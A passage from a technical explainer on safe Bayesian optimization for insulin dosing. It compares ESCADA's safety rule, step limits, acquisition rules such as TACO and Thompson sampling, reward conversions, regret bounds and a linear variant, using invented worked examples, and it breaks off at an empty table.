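ESCADA's rule is stricter than necessary in requiring the same certified dose to pass both tests. SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt for several constraints that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, can check the lower limit using one dose and the upper limit using another. Suppose the initial safe set contains 3.5 and 6 U, and one trial of each has given glucose intervals of 147.5 to 167.5 and 72.5 to 92.5 mg/dl, respectively. SafeOpt-MC certifies 5 U because the result at 3.5 U implies that glucose at 5 U is at least 102.5 mg/dl, and the result at 6 U implies that it is at most 122.5 mg/dl. ESCADA rejects 5 U because the result at 3.5 U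 alone allows glucose as high as 212.5 mg/dl, and the result at 6 U alone allows it as low as 42.5 mg/dl. Both rules are sound, and ESCADA could use the looser one without a second model.

### Why every recommended dose is safe

The safety proof requires that the patient's true response f never changes faster than L allows, and that the confidence intervals for all doses, meals and rounds contain the true values simultaneously. Demirel and colleagues choose the width of the intervals so that the second condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability the user sets in advance.

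Suppose both facts hold. The proof then goes by induction over the rounds:

1. Before the first round, every dose in the safe set is safe, by assumption.
2. Suppose every dose in the set is safe after round n − 1. These doses stay in the set in round n, and they remain safe because f does not change.
3. Any dose d′ that joins in round n does so because some certified dose d passed both tests. Therefore

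f(d′) ≥ f(d) − L × distance ≥ l(d) − L × distance ≥ Tmin

f(d′) ≤ f(d) + L × distance ≤ u(d) + L × distance ≤ Tmax

In each line, the first inequality comes from the Lipschitz constant, the second from the confidence interval and the third from ESCADA's test. So every dose in the set is safe after round n as well. ESCADA recommends only doses from this set, so with probability at least 1 − δ it never recommends an unsafe one during the whole treatment. With δ = 0.05, the chance that even one recommended dose breaks a limit is at most 5%. The argument doesn't depend on how ESCADA chooses among the certified doses, so any other way of choosing from the same set would have the same guarantee.

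The two lines in step 3 rely only on the interval for d being correct, not on d being safe. This matters if the initial safe set mistakenly includes an unsafe dose. The true outcome of that dose lies outside the band, so a correct interval for it must extend outside too, and one of the two tests fails at any distance. The dose therefore can't be used to certify any dose. But it is also never removed from the set, and the rule allows ESCADA to recommend it.

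The theorem, like the constraint, applies to f, the outcome without noise. If a dose leaves f at 75 mg/dl, and the noise is day-to-day variation in the patient's body with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dl, the dose counts as safe even though the patient has hypoglycemia after about 31% of such meals. Stenger and colleagues define safe optimization more strictly, by applying the limit to the noisy outcome. A designer could come closer to meeting that definition by giving ESCADA a narrower band, such as 90 to 160 mg/dl, which leaves two standard deviations of noise on each side.

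The failure probability δ enters only through the confidence intervals. In Menn and colleagues' method for their test car, the interval is the measured value plus or minus a known bound on the measurement error, so the guarantee is certain rather than probable. A glucose reading of 142.5 mg/dl from a meter that is never off by more than 10 mg/dl would give the same interval as in the table. But this method requires a hard bound on the error, and the Gaussian noise that Demirel and colleagues assume has none.

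### The longest possible step

A dose whose interval runs from l to u can certify other doses up to this distance away:

step = the smaller of (l − Tmin) and (Tmax − u), divided by L

The two margins add up to the width of the band minus the width of the interval. The smaller one can be at most half of that sum, so

step ≤ (band width − interval width) / (2L)

In the running example, the limit is (110 − 20)/(2 × 30) = 1.5 U. Only a trial of 4.58 U would reach this limit, because that dose centers the interval at 125 mg/dl, the middle of the band. A method that checks only a floor has no such limit, which is why SafeOpt's steps kept growing in the earlier example.

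If the interval at a dose is wider than the band, the step limit is negative, and the dose can't be used to certify any dose, including itself. In the invented example from the introduction to Gaussian processes, the standard deviation was 40 mg/dl before any trial. An interval of two standard deviations on either side is therefore 160 mg/dl wide, while the band is 110 mg/dl wide. One trial of 5 U narrows the interval at that dose to about 39 mg/dl, which allows a step of up to 1.2 U. At the nearby dose with a correlation of 0.9, the interval is 78 mg/dl wide and the step limit is 0.5 U. At the dose with a correlation of 0.5, the interval is still 140 mg/dl wide, so that dose can't help expand the set until the learner has tried it or a dose closer to it.

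In this formula, more cautious assumptions lower the limit. Doubling L to 60 halves it to 0.75 U. Narrowing the band to 90–160 mg/dl instead, to allow for noise, cuts it to 0.83 U.

The intervals in the theorem itself are far too wide for any of this to work. They extend √β standard deviations on either side of the prediction, with

β = 2L² + 300 γ (ln(n/δ))³

where n is the round and γ is the most that n trials could reveal about f. With the same invented model, noise of 10 mg/dl and δ = 0.05, the multiple is already more than 160 in the second round. The interval at the dose just tried would extend more than 1,500 mg/dl in each direction. Repeating that dose narrows the interval only slowly, since β also grows, and it would take more than 200,000 meals to get the interval inside the band. Until then, ESCADA could recommend only its initial safe doses.

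The theorem is correct, but a patient can benefit from ESCADA's expansion rule only if the designer uses much narrower intervals than the theorem requires. Berkenkamp and colleagues rely on a later formula without the factor of 300 or the cubed logarithm, which makes the intervals much narrower. Stenger and colleagues report that in practice most designers of safe optimization methods set the multiple to a constant such as 2 or 3, and that this often invalidates the guarantee.

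### What the direction of the effect is worth

In the running example, the ceiling of 180 mg/dl kept ESCADA from going above 4.92 U after the trial of 4 U. L limits how fast glucose can change per unit of insulin in either direction, so the rule has to allow for an extra unit raising glucose by 30 mg/dl. More insulin actually lowers glucose, so a larger dose can't take the patient above the ceiling if 4 U didn't.

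If the direction of the dose's effect were known, a learner would need only the floor test for larger doses and only the ceiling test for smaller ones. From 4 U it could go up by 62.5/30 = 2.08 U, to 6.08 U, and down by 0.92 U, to 3.08 U. This single trial would certify the same range that ESCADA needs two trials to certify.

The difference is larger for a patient who starts close to the upper glucose limit. Suppose the initial dose is 3.25 U, which leaves glucose at 165 mg/dl, and ESCADA always tries the highest dose it has certified.

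| Dose tried | Glucose after the meal | Upper end of interval | Margin below 180 | Highest dose then certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 U | 165 mg/dl | 175 | 5 | 3.42 U |
| 3.42 U | 160 mg/dl | 170 | 10 | 3.75 U |
| 3.75 U | 150 mg/dl | 160 | 20 | 4.42 U |
| 4.42 U | 130 mg/dl | 140 | 40 | 5.75 U |

ESCADA needs four meals to certify the target dose of 5 U. At each meal, the upper limit restricts which doses it can certify, even though raising the dose moves glucose away from that limit. A learner that knew higher doses lower glucose would certify every dose up to 6.08 U after the first meal.

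Losalka and Scarlett (2023), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, studied how a learner with one limit benefits from knowing which direction can raise the outcome. The outcome must stay below a cap, and it never falls when a "safety variable", such as the dose of a toxic drug, goes up. For each type of patient, their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the highest dose whose upper confidence bound equals the cap. It then tries the candidate with the most uncertain outcome. It needs no Lipschitz constant and no list of possible expanders. In a simulated trial of a drug that is more toxic for older patients, M-SafeUCB closely estimated the highest tolerable dose for each age and never chose an unsafe one. SafeOpt found the safe region about equally well but needed far more computation.

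They also show that every safe action is reachable in their setting, provided that the lowest value of the safety variable is always safe. The learner can then start any patient at the lowest dose and increase it gradually. This condition fails when there is both a lower and an upper limit. Neither the lowest nor the highest insulin dose is safe to start from, so the learner still needs an initial dose between them for every meal.

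With a band, the safe doses for any one meal still form a single unbroken range. If 3.5 and 6 U are both safe, glucose at any dose between them must lie between its values at those two doses, and so inside the band. This argument doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, and it would also settle the earlier case in which ESCADA rejects 5 U. Stenger and colleagues note that a designer can build such knowledge into the Gaussian process by allowing only functions that only rise or only fall.

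Because ESCADA's rule does not make this assumption, it also works for variables whose response changes direction. For insulin, however, the direction is known, and ignoring it means the patient's blood glucose is off target after more meals.

### Reachable doses and safe paths

How far could the safe set grow if the learner had plenty of trials? To answer this, Demirel and colleagues imagine a learner that knows f up to a small error ε at every dose it has certified. In one step, it can add any dose d′ for which some certified dose d satisfies

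f(d) − L × distance(d, d′) − ε ≥ Tmin and f(d) + L × distance(d, d′) + ε ≤ Tmax

The reachable set consists of all the actions the learner can reach by repeating this step, starting from the initial safe set. In the running example, with an ε of 10 mg/dl, it is 3.08 to 6.08 U, the same range as before.

Berkenkamp and colleagues use the same kind of benchmark, and so does *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025). The latter notes that a method that certifies a dose by its own confidence interval, without a Lipschitz constant, loses its guarantee about how much of the safe region it will explore. It may be just as safe but stop exploring early.

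The definition of the reachable set doesn't make it easy to see whether a particular dose belongs to it. Demirel and colleagues therefore introduce a simpler condition, the safe path. Two doses have a safe path between them if every dose from one to the other keeps the outcome more than ε away from both limits. Call the smallest remaining margin along the path η. Then

η = the smallest value, over all doses d on the path, of f(d) − Tmin − ε and Tmax − ε − f(d)

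and the path is safe if η is greater than zero. At every point on such a path the learner can take a step of at least η/L in the direction of its goal. The steps can't shrink toward zero, so the learner arrives after a finite number of them. ESCADA's bound on regret assumes a safe path from an initial dose to the best one.

With ε = 10, the smallest margin between 4 and 5 U is at 4 U, where glucose is 27.5 mg/dl below the reduced ceiling of 170. Each step therefore covers at least 27.5/30 = 0.92 U, so two steps are enough to get from 4 to 5 U. Starting from 3.25 U, the smallest margin is only 5 mg/dl, so each step covers at least 0.17 U and 5 U is reached within 11 steps. The table above shows that four steps are enough. The bound of 11 is higher because it assumes the smallest margin at every step, while the actual margin grows along the way.

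The target must lie more than ε inside both limits, or no safe path can end there. With a target of 112.5 mg/dl, ε must be below 42.5 mg/dl. A very noisy meter makes this harder because the learner needs more trials to reduce its uncertainty to a given ε.

### When the safe doses come in two pieces

A safe path can fail to exist even between two perfectly safe actions, and a band makes this more likely than a floor does. Consider a variable that first rises and then falls as the action x increases:

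f(x) = 200 − 10(x − 5)²

With a floor of 70 and no ceiling, x is safe if (x − 5)² is at most 13, which gives one range from about 1.39 to 8.61. A ceiling of 180 also requires (x − 5)² to be at least 2, which splits the safe actions into two ranges, from about 1.39 to 3.59 and from about 6.41 to 8.61. Between these ranges the outcome exceeds the ceiling, with a peak of 200 at x = 5.

A learner that starts in one safe range can't reach the other. Each step certifies every action within a certain distance, and the proof guarantees that all of these are safe, so no step can extend across the unsafe actions in the gap. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) prove in *GoSafeOpt* that SafeOpt can find the best action, after any number of trials, only if that action was discoverable from the initial safe set.

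A learner that is leveling can often still reach its target when it is stuck in one range. In this example, the outcome is at the floor at one end of each range and at the ceiling at the other. It changes continuously in between, so it passes through every level in the band, including the target. A target of 112.5 can be reached at x = 2.04 in one range and at x = 7.96 in the other. A learner that maximizes a separate measure of performance is not assured of reaching the best value, which may lie in the other range.

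Leveling has a problem when the outcome meets the same limit at both ends of a range. Suppose the outcome enters the band at 180, dips to 150, and climbs back above 180. A learner that starts in this dip will never get closer than 150 to the target of 112.5, even if other actions hit the target exactly. It may also matter which of two good actions the learner finds, for instance if x is the amount of an expensive drug.

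The safe insulin doses for a single meal can't split into separate ranges, because glucose only falls as the dose rises. The risk of a split is greater when the response changes direction as the action increases. If the designer knows a safe action in each range, the simplest remedy is to include both in the initial safe set.

### Crossing the gap with a backup policy

If nobody knows a safe action on the other side, the learner has to try one that it can't certify. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, found a way to do this safely with robots. SafeOpt chooses the settings of a controller, runs the robot and looks at the result afterwards. GoSafe watches the robot during the run and can change the controller before anything breaks. It has three stages:

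1. Search the safe region around the initial controller, as SafeOpt does.
2. Run controllers from other starting positions where they are known to be safe, to learn which controller can keep the robot safe from which position. These controllers serve as backups.
3. Try a controller from anywhere, including the uncertified ones. If the robot gets to the edge of the positions for which a backup exists, switch to the backup. If the run ends without a switch, the new controller is safe, and GoSafe goes back to the first stage to explore around it.

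GoSafe keeps a list of the runs it interrupted. An interrupted controller isn't necessarily unsafe, so GoSafe may try it again once it has backups for more positions.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. The arm and the pole each had to stay within 90 degrees of the center on either side. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, GoSafe began to try uncertified controllers. It interrupted most of these runs but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A constrained method that permits failures during the search found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

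The second stage is impractical for robots with many joints because they have too many starting positions to explore. Sukhija and colleagues removed the need for it in GoSafeOpt. A controller that completes a run safely is also safe from every position the robot passed through, so each safe run supplies a series of backups. During an uncertified run, GoSafeOpt switches to a backup unless some stored position is close enough to guarantee safety until the next measurement. In 20 simulated runs with a robot arm, 99.9% of the trials were safe, and GoSafeOpt found a separate region that SafeOpt missed. On a real arm that had to follow a path next to a wall, it completed three runs of 50 trials each without a violation.

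These methods assume that someone can measure the state often enough, that it can't change much between measurements, and that some available action can still prevent a violation. Losalka and Scarlett point out that the last condition may not hold for a drug, because it may be impossible to change a dose after giving it. For example, suppose a patient's glucose is 90 mg/dl and 2 U of mealtime insulin from the last injection have yet to act. With a correction factor of 30 mg/dl per unit, the remaining insulin would lower glucose to 30 mg/dl. No insulin dose can prevent this, even if a glucose monitor detects the danger.

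Sugar or glucagon would be a backup only if the algorithm could deliver it or the patient could be relied on to take it in time. A drug that wears off within minutes and is given by continuous drip is easier to handle, because the algorithm can change the rate as it measures the effect. The backup still has to be a rate that has already kept the patient inside the band, because stopping the drip is usually unsafe. For example, a patient receiving a drug to raise dangerously low blood pressure would fall back below the lower limit without it.

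## Choosing the action closest to a target

Once a learner has certified a range of doses, it needs an acquisition rule to pick one of them. Many bandit algorithms use optimism in the face of uncertainty, which treats each action as if it will have the best outcome its confidence interval allows. GP-UCB, for example, picks the action with the highest upper bound. The trial then either yields a good outcome or lowers an estimate that was too high, in which case the learner can try another action.

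This works when more is always better. In leveling the best outcome is a value in the middle, so "the best outcome the interval allows" has to mean the one closest to the target. Suppose a learner in the running example has certified four doses, with these invented predictions:

| Dose | Predicted glucose (mg/dl) | Confidence interval (mg/dl) | Smallest possible distance from 112.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
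| 4 U | 142.5 | 132.5 to 152.5 | 20 |
| 4.5 U | 127.5 | 107.5 to 147.5 | 0 |
| 5 U | 115 | 85 to 145 | 0 |
| 5.5 U | 107.5 | 72.5 to 142.5 | 0 |

GP-UCB applied directly to glucose would choose 4 U, the only dose certain to miss the target. Optimism about the distance to the target rules out 4 U but leaves the other three doses tied, since each might hit the target exactly. In their paper on the linear case, Demirel and colleagues describe an optimistic choice in leveling as one whose estimated outcome equals the target, whereas in ordinary bandits the estimate must be at least as high as the best true outcome. A leveling algorithm therefore needs another way to choose among the doses that might hit the target.

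### Target tracking for electricity demand

Brégère, Gaillard and colleagues had already studied a target in the middle of the range, though without safety limits, in *Target Tracking for Contextual Bandits* (2019). Their learner is an electricity provider that wants average consumption to follow a target that changes every half hour. It chooses what shares of its customers get the low, normal and high prices. The context includes the temperature, the time of day and the day of the week.

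The algorithm estimates the squared distance from the target for every mix of prices, subtracts a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the mix with the lowest result. In the simplest version the bonus is the square of half the interval's width:

score = (prediction − target)² − (half-width)²

For the doses in the table, the scores are 800 for 4 U, −175 for 4.5 U, −894 for 5 U and −1,200 for 5.5 U. The rule would choose 5.5 U, because that dose has a prediction near the target and the widest interval.

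Brégère and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulator fitted to data from 980 London households. After a simulated year in which everyone paid the normal price, the algorithm had one January to learn the effects of the other prices. On the first day it mostly sent the same price to everyone. By the end of the month it was splitting customers between two prices to reach consumption levels between those that each price would produce alone.

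When all customers shared the same random variation, average consumption ended up close to the target. When the variation depended on the price, average consumption stayed slightly off target because the algorithm was also designed to keep consumption predictable. The same could happen with a drug if some doses made the outcome more variable than others. ESCADA does not address this possibility because it assumes equal noise at every dose.

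### ESCADA's rule

ESCADA's acquisition rule is called TACO, for target-based confident acquisition. For each meal, it works as follows:

1. Keep the certified doses whose confidence interval contains the target.
2. If there are any, choose the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the target.
3. If there are none, choose the certified dose with the widest interval.

In the table above, TACO discards 4 U and chooses 5 U, whose predicted outcome is 2.5 mg/dl from the target. Before applying these steps, TACO narrows the model's intervals where it can, using the Lipschitz constant's limit on how much outcomes at neighboring doses can differ. In step 3, it chooses only from a finite grid of doses.

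The table below follows TACO for six identical meals, starting from a single safe dose of 3.25 U. As in the earlier examples, trying a dose narrows its interval to 10 mg/dl on either side of the true value, and L is 30 mg/dl per unit. An untried dose has the interval of the nearest tried dose, widened at each end by 30 mg/dl for every unit between the two doses.

| Meal | Certified doses | Doses that might hit the target | TACO's choice | Glucose after the meal |
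|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 U | 3.25 U | 3.25 U | 165 mg/dl |
| 2 | 3.08 to 3.42 U | none | 3.42 U | 160 mg/dl |
| 3 | 3.08 to 3.75 U | none | 3.75 U | 150 mg/dl |
| 4 | 3.08 to 4.42 U | none | 4.42 U | 130 mg/dl |
| 5 | 3.08 to 5.75 U | 4.67 to 5.75 U | 5.12 U | 109 mg/dl |
| 6 | 3.08 to 6.08 U | 4.67 to 6.08 U | 5 U | 112.5 mg/dl |

At the first meal only one dose is certified, and its interval is still wide enough to include the target. For the next three meals every certified dose leaves glucose too high, so TACO explores by trying the dose with the widest interval. That dose is at the edge of the safe set, furthest from any tried dose, and trying it expands the set. At the second meal 3.08 and 3.42 U are tied. If TACO had chosen 3.08 U, glucose would have been 170 mg/dl, the interval would have touched the upper limit, and the trial would have certified no new doses.

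By the fifth meal, some doses might hit the target, so the predictions determine which dose is chosen. The table assumes that the model slightly underestimates the effect of insulin beyond 4.42 U, at 25 mg/dl per unit instead of 30. The model therefore predicts 112.5 mg/dl at 5.12 U, but that dose is slightly too large. The result corrects the estimate, and the next dose hits the target.

Unlike SafeOpt, TACO does not choose doses purely to gain information unless it has ruled out every certified dose. It can also reject a dose whose prediction is close to the target in favor of a more uncertain one. Suppose one dose has a prediction of 118 mg/dl and an interval of 116 to 120, and another has a prediction of 130 and an interval of 90 to 170. TACO chooses the second dose because the first almost certainly misses the target by a few mg/dl.

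But if the model predicts exactly 112.5 at some certified dose, TACO will normally choose that dose no matter how uncertain the prediction is. Choosing the action with the best prediction is a poor strategy in ordinary bandits, where a learner can settle on a mediocre action and never find out that another is better. The strategy works better in leveling because the learner knows the best possible outcome in advance. If a dose misses the target, the learner can see this from the glucose reading, and repeated trials move the prediction at that dose away from the target until TACO chooses a different one.

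### Choosing with a random curve

Demirel and colleagues also tested a rule based on Thompson sampling, a common alternative to confidence bounds. At each meal, the algorithm draws a random response curve from the Gaussian process, with curves that are more plausible given the data more likely to be drawn. It then recommends the dose at which that curve comes closest to the target. While the model is uncertain, the curves differ a lot and the algorithm tries a range of doses. As data accumulate, the curves and the recommended doses vary less. The safe version uses the same rule but chooses only from certified doses.

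Demirel and colleagues object that this rule is inconsistent. Suppose the model predicts 112.5 mg/dl at 5 U and a drop of 30 mg/dl for each further unit. The algorithm recommends 5.25 U if the random curve lies 7.5 mg/dl above the prediction, and 4.75 U if it lies 7.5 mg/dl below. A doctor who asked twice about the same patient and meal could receive both answers. TACO always gives the same answer for the same history, and the doctor can follow the reason for it.

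A designer could store the random curve so that repeated questions get the same answer, but the doctor would still have no medical reason to choose 5.25 U over 4.75 U. Demirel and colleagues prove a regret bound for Thompson sampling in the linear case, but not for the Gaussian process version.

### Maximizing a reward instead

Instead of using a new rule, a designer can turn leveling into ordinary maximization by defining a reward that is highest at the target, such as −|outcome − target|, and running a standard algorithm on it. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends this conversion, with either the distance or its square, for experiments that aim at a particular film thickness or emission wavelength.

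The conversion makes the best dose harder to find, though it doesn't change which dose is best. In the running example, glucose changes linearly with dose, but the reward −|glucose − 112.5| rises by 30 for each unit up to 5 U and falls by 30 for each unit after that, so it has a sharp corner at the best dose. Gaussian processes with the usual smooth kernels round off such corners, which makes the model least accurate near the best dose, where accuracy matters most.

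The reward also doesn't show whether the dose was too large or too small. A glucose of 142.5 mg/dl after 4 U means that the next dose should be larger, but a reward of −30 could equally mean that glucose was 82.5. If the reward rises from −60 at 3 U to −30 at 4 U, an algorithm that maximizes the reward may predict further increases at 6 and 7 U, because it isn't given the reward's upper limit of zero, although 7 U causes hypoglycemia.

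Measurement error also distorts the reward. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dl, a dose that hits the target exactly earns an average reward of about −8, because errors in both directions count as distance. A dose that misses by 10 mg/dl earns about −11.7 on average, so the error shrinks the difference between the two doses from 10 to less than 4. *Bayesian Target-Vector Optimization for Efficient Parameter Reconstruction* (2022) makes a related criticism of the squared distance. A Gaussian process fitted to it is necessarily wrong, because it gives some probability to negative squared distances, which are impossible.

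The remedy is to model the outcome and calculate the reward from it. *Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions* (Astudillo and Frazier, 2019) develops this approach for any objective that is a known function of something measurable. In the paper's experiments, the gap to the optimum was several orders of magnitude smaller than with standard methods.

Ye, Goli and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design*, examined when it helps to model the outcome rather than the reward directly. They prove that observing the outcome adds no information if every reward corresponds to exactly one outcome and both methods start from the same assumptions. The gains were large when different outcomes could give the same reward. One of their test functions was the squared distance of an outcome from 3, which is effectively a leveling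 task. For this function, modeling the outcome reduced the final gap to the optimum by 99.6% over 20 pairs of runs with 45 trials each. For the cube of the outcome, which is a one-to-one function, the average reduction was 17% and not statistically significant. The benefit was far smaller when the learner had to balance two objectives, and for the squared distance it was no longer significant.

Modeling only the reward also makes it harder to keep glucose safe, because a reward of −50 could mean either a safe glucose of 162.5 mg/dl or hypoglycemia at 62.5 mg/dl. The target is not the midpoint of the safe band, so a learner that models only the distance from the target would have to keep glucose between 70 and 155 mg/dl. Using the full band requires a second Gaussian process for glucose itself, which doubles the computation.

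### A test with three rewards

Demirel and colleagues compared TACO and Thompson sampling with GP-UCB on three rewards, where x is the distance between the measured glucose and the target:

- absolute distance: −x
- logarithmic: −ln(x + 1)
- exponential: 1 − e^(x/20)

All three are highest at the target, but their shapes differ greatly.

| Distance from target (mg/dl) | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
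| Absolute distance | 0 | −10 | −30 | −60 | −150 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | −2.4 | −3.4 | −4.1 | −5.0 |
| Exponential | 0 | −0.6 | −3.5 | −19 | −1,807 |

The logarithmic reward has a narrow spike at the target and is almost flat elsewhere, so a learner far from the target gets little guidance. The exponential reward gives a single very bad dose a value so extreme that the differences between good doses are negligible by comparison.

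Each algorithm made 13,500 dose recommendations, covering 30 virtual patients with 30 different meals per patient and 15 recommendations per meal. None used the safety mechanism, so the test compares only the acquisition rules.

| Algorithm | Glucose after the meal, mean ± standard deviation (mg/dl) | Below 70 mg/dl | Above 180 mg/dl | Low glucose index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB, logarithmic | 124.1 ± 87.0 | 26.2% | 17.9% | 15.4 |
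| GP-UCB, exponential | 103.7 ± 59.4 | 28.7% | 8.0% | 16.0 |
| GP-UCB, absolute distance | 111.0 ± 32.6 | 6.5% | 2.2% | 3.45 |
| Thompson sampling | 112.4 ± 14.4 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.53 |
| TACO | 113.7 ± 19.2 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.07 |

GP-UCB caused hypoglycemia more than four times as often with the exponential reward as with absolute distance. Even with absolute distance, the number of meals followed by hypoglycemia was about 875 for GP-UCB, compared with about 144 for Thompson sampling and 14 for TACO. GP-UCB's average glucose with absolute distance was still almost as close to the target as TACO's, because the low and high results canceled out.

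Thompson sampling kept glucose more tightly around the target than TACO did and caused less hyperglycemia. But it caused about ten times as much hypoglycemia, which is the more urgent danger with insulin.

The logarithmic and exponential rewards are poor choices that an experienced designer might avoid, so absolute distance is the fairest comparison. Unlike TACO, GP-UCB models the reward instead of glucose, and it also uses a different rule to pick the dose. Thompson sampling uses TACO's model of glucose and also did much better than GP-UCB, which suggests that the model accounts for most of the difference between TACO and GP-UCB. Isolating the effect of TACO's rule would require testing it against other rules that use the same model, such as the score that Brégère and colleagues use.

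Materials scientists have developed several such rules. *Materials design with target-oriented Bayesian optimization* (2025) reports a search for an alloy that changes shape at a chosen temperature. After three rounds of experiments, the search found an alloy whose transformation temperature was 2.66 °C from the target.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Range-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Discovering Diverse Designs within Target Property Windows*, choose the candidate most likely to fall inside a target range. On 12 benchmark tasks, this rule found larger and more varied sets of valid designs, on average, than rules based on the distance from a target. They wanted many different designs, and any value inside the range was equally good. If the range were the whole glucose band, a dose with a prediction of 90 mg/dl and a standard deviation of 5 would be almost sure to stay inside, while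 one with a prediction of 112.5 and a standard deviation of 30 would have a 91% chance. The rule would select the first dose, so it would tend to repeat familiar doses instead of approaching the target.

### How fast the regret grows

Demirel and colleagues prove a bound on TACO's regret, first for the case without safety limits. They assume, as in the safety proof, that every confidence interval contains the true outcome. Some dose hits the target exactly, so its interval must contain the target. TACO may choose any dose in this case, so step 1 always leaves at least one candidate.

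The distance from the target at the chosen dose d has two parts:

|f(d) − T| ≤ |f(d) − prediction| + |prediction − T|

The true outcome lies in the interval, so the first part is at most half the interval's width. TACO chose a dose whose interval contains the target, so the second part is also at most half the width. Each half-width is √β standard deviations, which gives

|f(d) − T| ≤ 2√β σ(d)

A large miss is therefore possible only at a dose where the model was very uncertain, and trying that dose reduces the uncertainty. The total uncertainty that N trials can encounter is limited by γ, the most that they could reveal about f. Adding up the squared distances gives at most Cβγ, where C depends only on the noise. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then turns this into a bound on the sum of the distances themselves:

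R ≤ √(C N β γ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any fixed sequence of meals. The average regret per meal shrinks toward zero if γ grows sufficiently slowly, which for most smooth response curves it does. (β contains γ as well, so γ has to grow more slowly than about √N.)

The proof uses only the fact that the chosen dose's interval contains the target, so any other way of choosing among the candidates in step 2 would have the same bound. Choosing the dose whose prediction is closest to the target helps in practice, because when the prediction equals the target, the miss is at most one half-width instead of two.

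For target tracking, Brégère and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than about N^(2/3) if the provider first has to estimate how the random variation depends on the price. If it already knows this, the rate improves to about √N. If all customers share the same variation and the target is always attainable, regret grows only like (ln N)². Part of the reason this last rate is much better than ESCADA's is that it measures regret in squared distances, which become tiny as the learner approaches the target. In ESCADA's proof, too, the bound on the squared distances has no factor of N.

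Safety limits complicate the proof because the dose that hits the target may not yet be certified. Every certified dose may then miss the target, as happened at meals 2 to 4 in the worked example. The theorem allows for the worst possible outcome in each such round:

R ≤ √(C N β γ) + (highest possible outcome) × (number of such rounds)

The number of such rounds is at most a constant that does not depend on N. In each round, TACO tries the dose with the widest interval, so the intervals on the finite grid shrink until the learner can take another step toward the target. If a safe path leads from an initial dose to the best one, finitely many steps are enough to reach it. Once the best dose is certified, its interval always contains the target, and the first part of the bound applies again. In the worked example, the three rounds added 47.5, 37.5 and 17.5 mg/dl to the regret, or 102.5 mg/dl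 in total.

This result applies only when a single context repeats forever, such as the same meal eaten from the same starting glucose. Each new kind of meal has its own safe set and may need its own rounds of exploration. If new kinds keep arriving, this exploration can keep adding regret. Demirel and colleagues say that a bound for mixed meals would require further assumptions about how regularly each kind recurs.

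Both bounds also rely on the very wide intervals that the safety theorem requires. With the same invented model as before and δ = 0.05, the bound without safety limits already exceeds 11,000 mg/dl per meal over 15 meals. By comparison, a patient in the running example who takes no insulin is only 150 mg/dl from the target. The theorems show that TACO eventually learns, but the bounds are too loose to be useful for judging how well it doses over a few weeks.

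## The linear case: a simpler model with a regret bound

ESCADA assumes little about the shape of the glucose response, and as a result its safety theorem needs intervals too wide to use. Demirel and colleagues also designed an algorithm that assumes much more. SALE-LTS, short for Safe Leveling via Linear Thompson Sampling, treats the outcome as a weighted sum of the context and the dose:

outcome = xᵀw + noise

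Here x is a list of numbers containing the context and the dose, and w contains one unknown weight for each of them. The running example already has this form:

glucose after the meal = 1 × starting glucose + 2 × grams of carbohydrate − 30 × dose

If we set the right-hand side equal to the target and solve for the dose, we get the bolus calculator's formula, with a correction factor of 30 and an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio of 30/2 = 15. Learning the weights therefore means tuning the calculator for one patient.

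### One round of SALE-LTS

1. The learner sees the context, so only the dose in x is still open.
2. It estimates the weights by regularized least squares. With past inputs x₁, x₂, … and outcomes y₁, y₂, …, the estimate is ŵ = V⁻¹(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + …), where V = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …. These weights fit the past outcomes as closely as possible, apart from a small penalty λ on large weights.
3. It forms an ellipsoid around the estimate, made up of all weights w with √((w − ŵ)ᵀV(w − ŵ)) ≤ r.
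4. It keeps the doses whose outcome is inside the band for every set of weights in the ellipsoid, and adds the doses it already knows to be safe.
5. It draws perturbed weights w̃ = ŵ + rV^(−1/2)η, where η is a random vector, for example from a normal distribution.
6. Among the doses from step 4, it picks the one whose outcome under w̃ is closest to the target.

The ellipsoid is long in directions with little data. If a patient always takes insulin in proportion to carbohydrate, the learner can predict the combined effect well but can't estimate the two weights separately. The perturbation is also largest in those directions, so the learner tries different doses where its estimates are least certain.

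The radius r has to be large enough for the ellipsoid to contain the true weights in every round with high probability. In round n it is

r = s√(d ln((1 + (n − 1)M²/λ)/δ′)) + W√λ

where s is the standard deviation of the noise, d the number of weights, M a bound on the length of x and W a bound on the length of w. The failure probability δ′ is δ/(4N) for a treatment of N rounds.

### The two-line safety test

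Checking every set of weights in the ellipsoid sounds laborious, but it reduces to two lines. For any w in the ellipsoid, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|xᵀw − xᵀŵ| ≤ √(xᵀV⁻¹x) × √((w − ŵ)ᵀV(w − ŵ)) ≤ r√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

The right-hand side is the margin of the prediction. Two points on the surface of the ellipsoid reach it exactly, one on each side, so the outcome can be anywhere within the margin and nowhere outside it. A dose therefore passes if

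xᵀŵ − r√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≥ Tmin

xᵀŵ + r√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≤ Tmax

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the learner knows that starting glucose has a weight of 1. Carbohydrate is measured in units of 10 g, so the other two true weights are 20 and −30. The patient has eaten the usual 60 g meal ten times, five with 4 U and five with 5 U, both known to be safe, and every reading happened to match the true line. With s = 10, λ = 0.01, M = 12, W = 50, N = 450 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 72.

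| Dose | Prediction (mg/dl) | Margin | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
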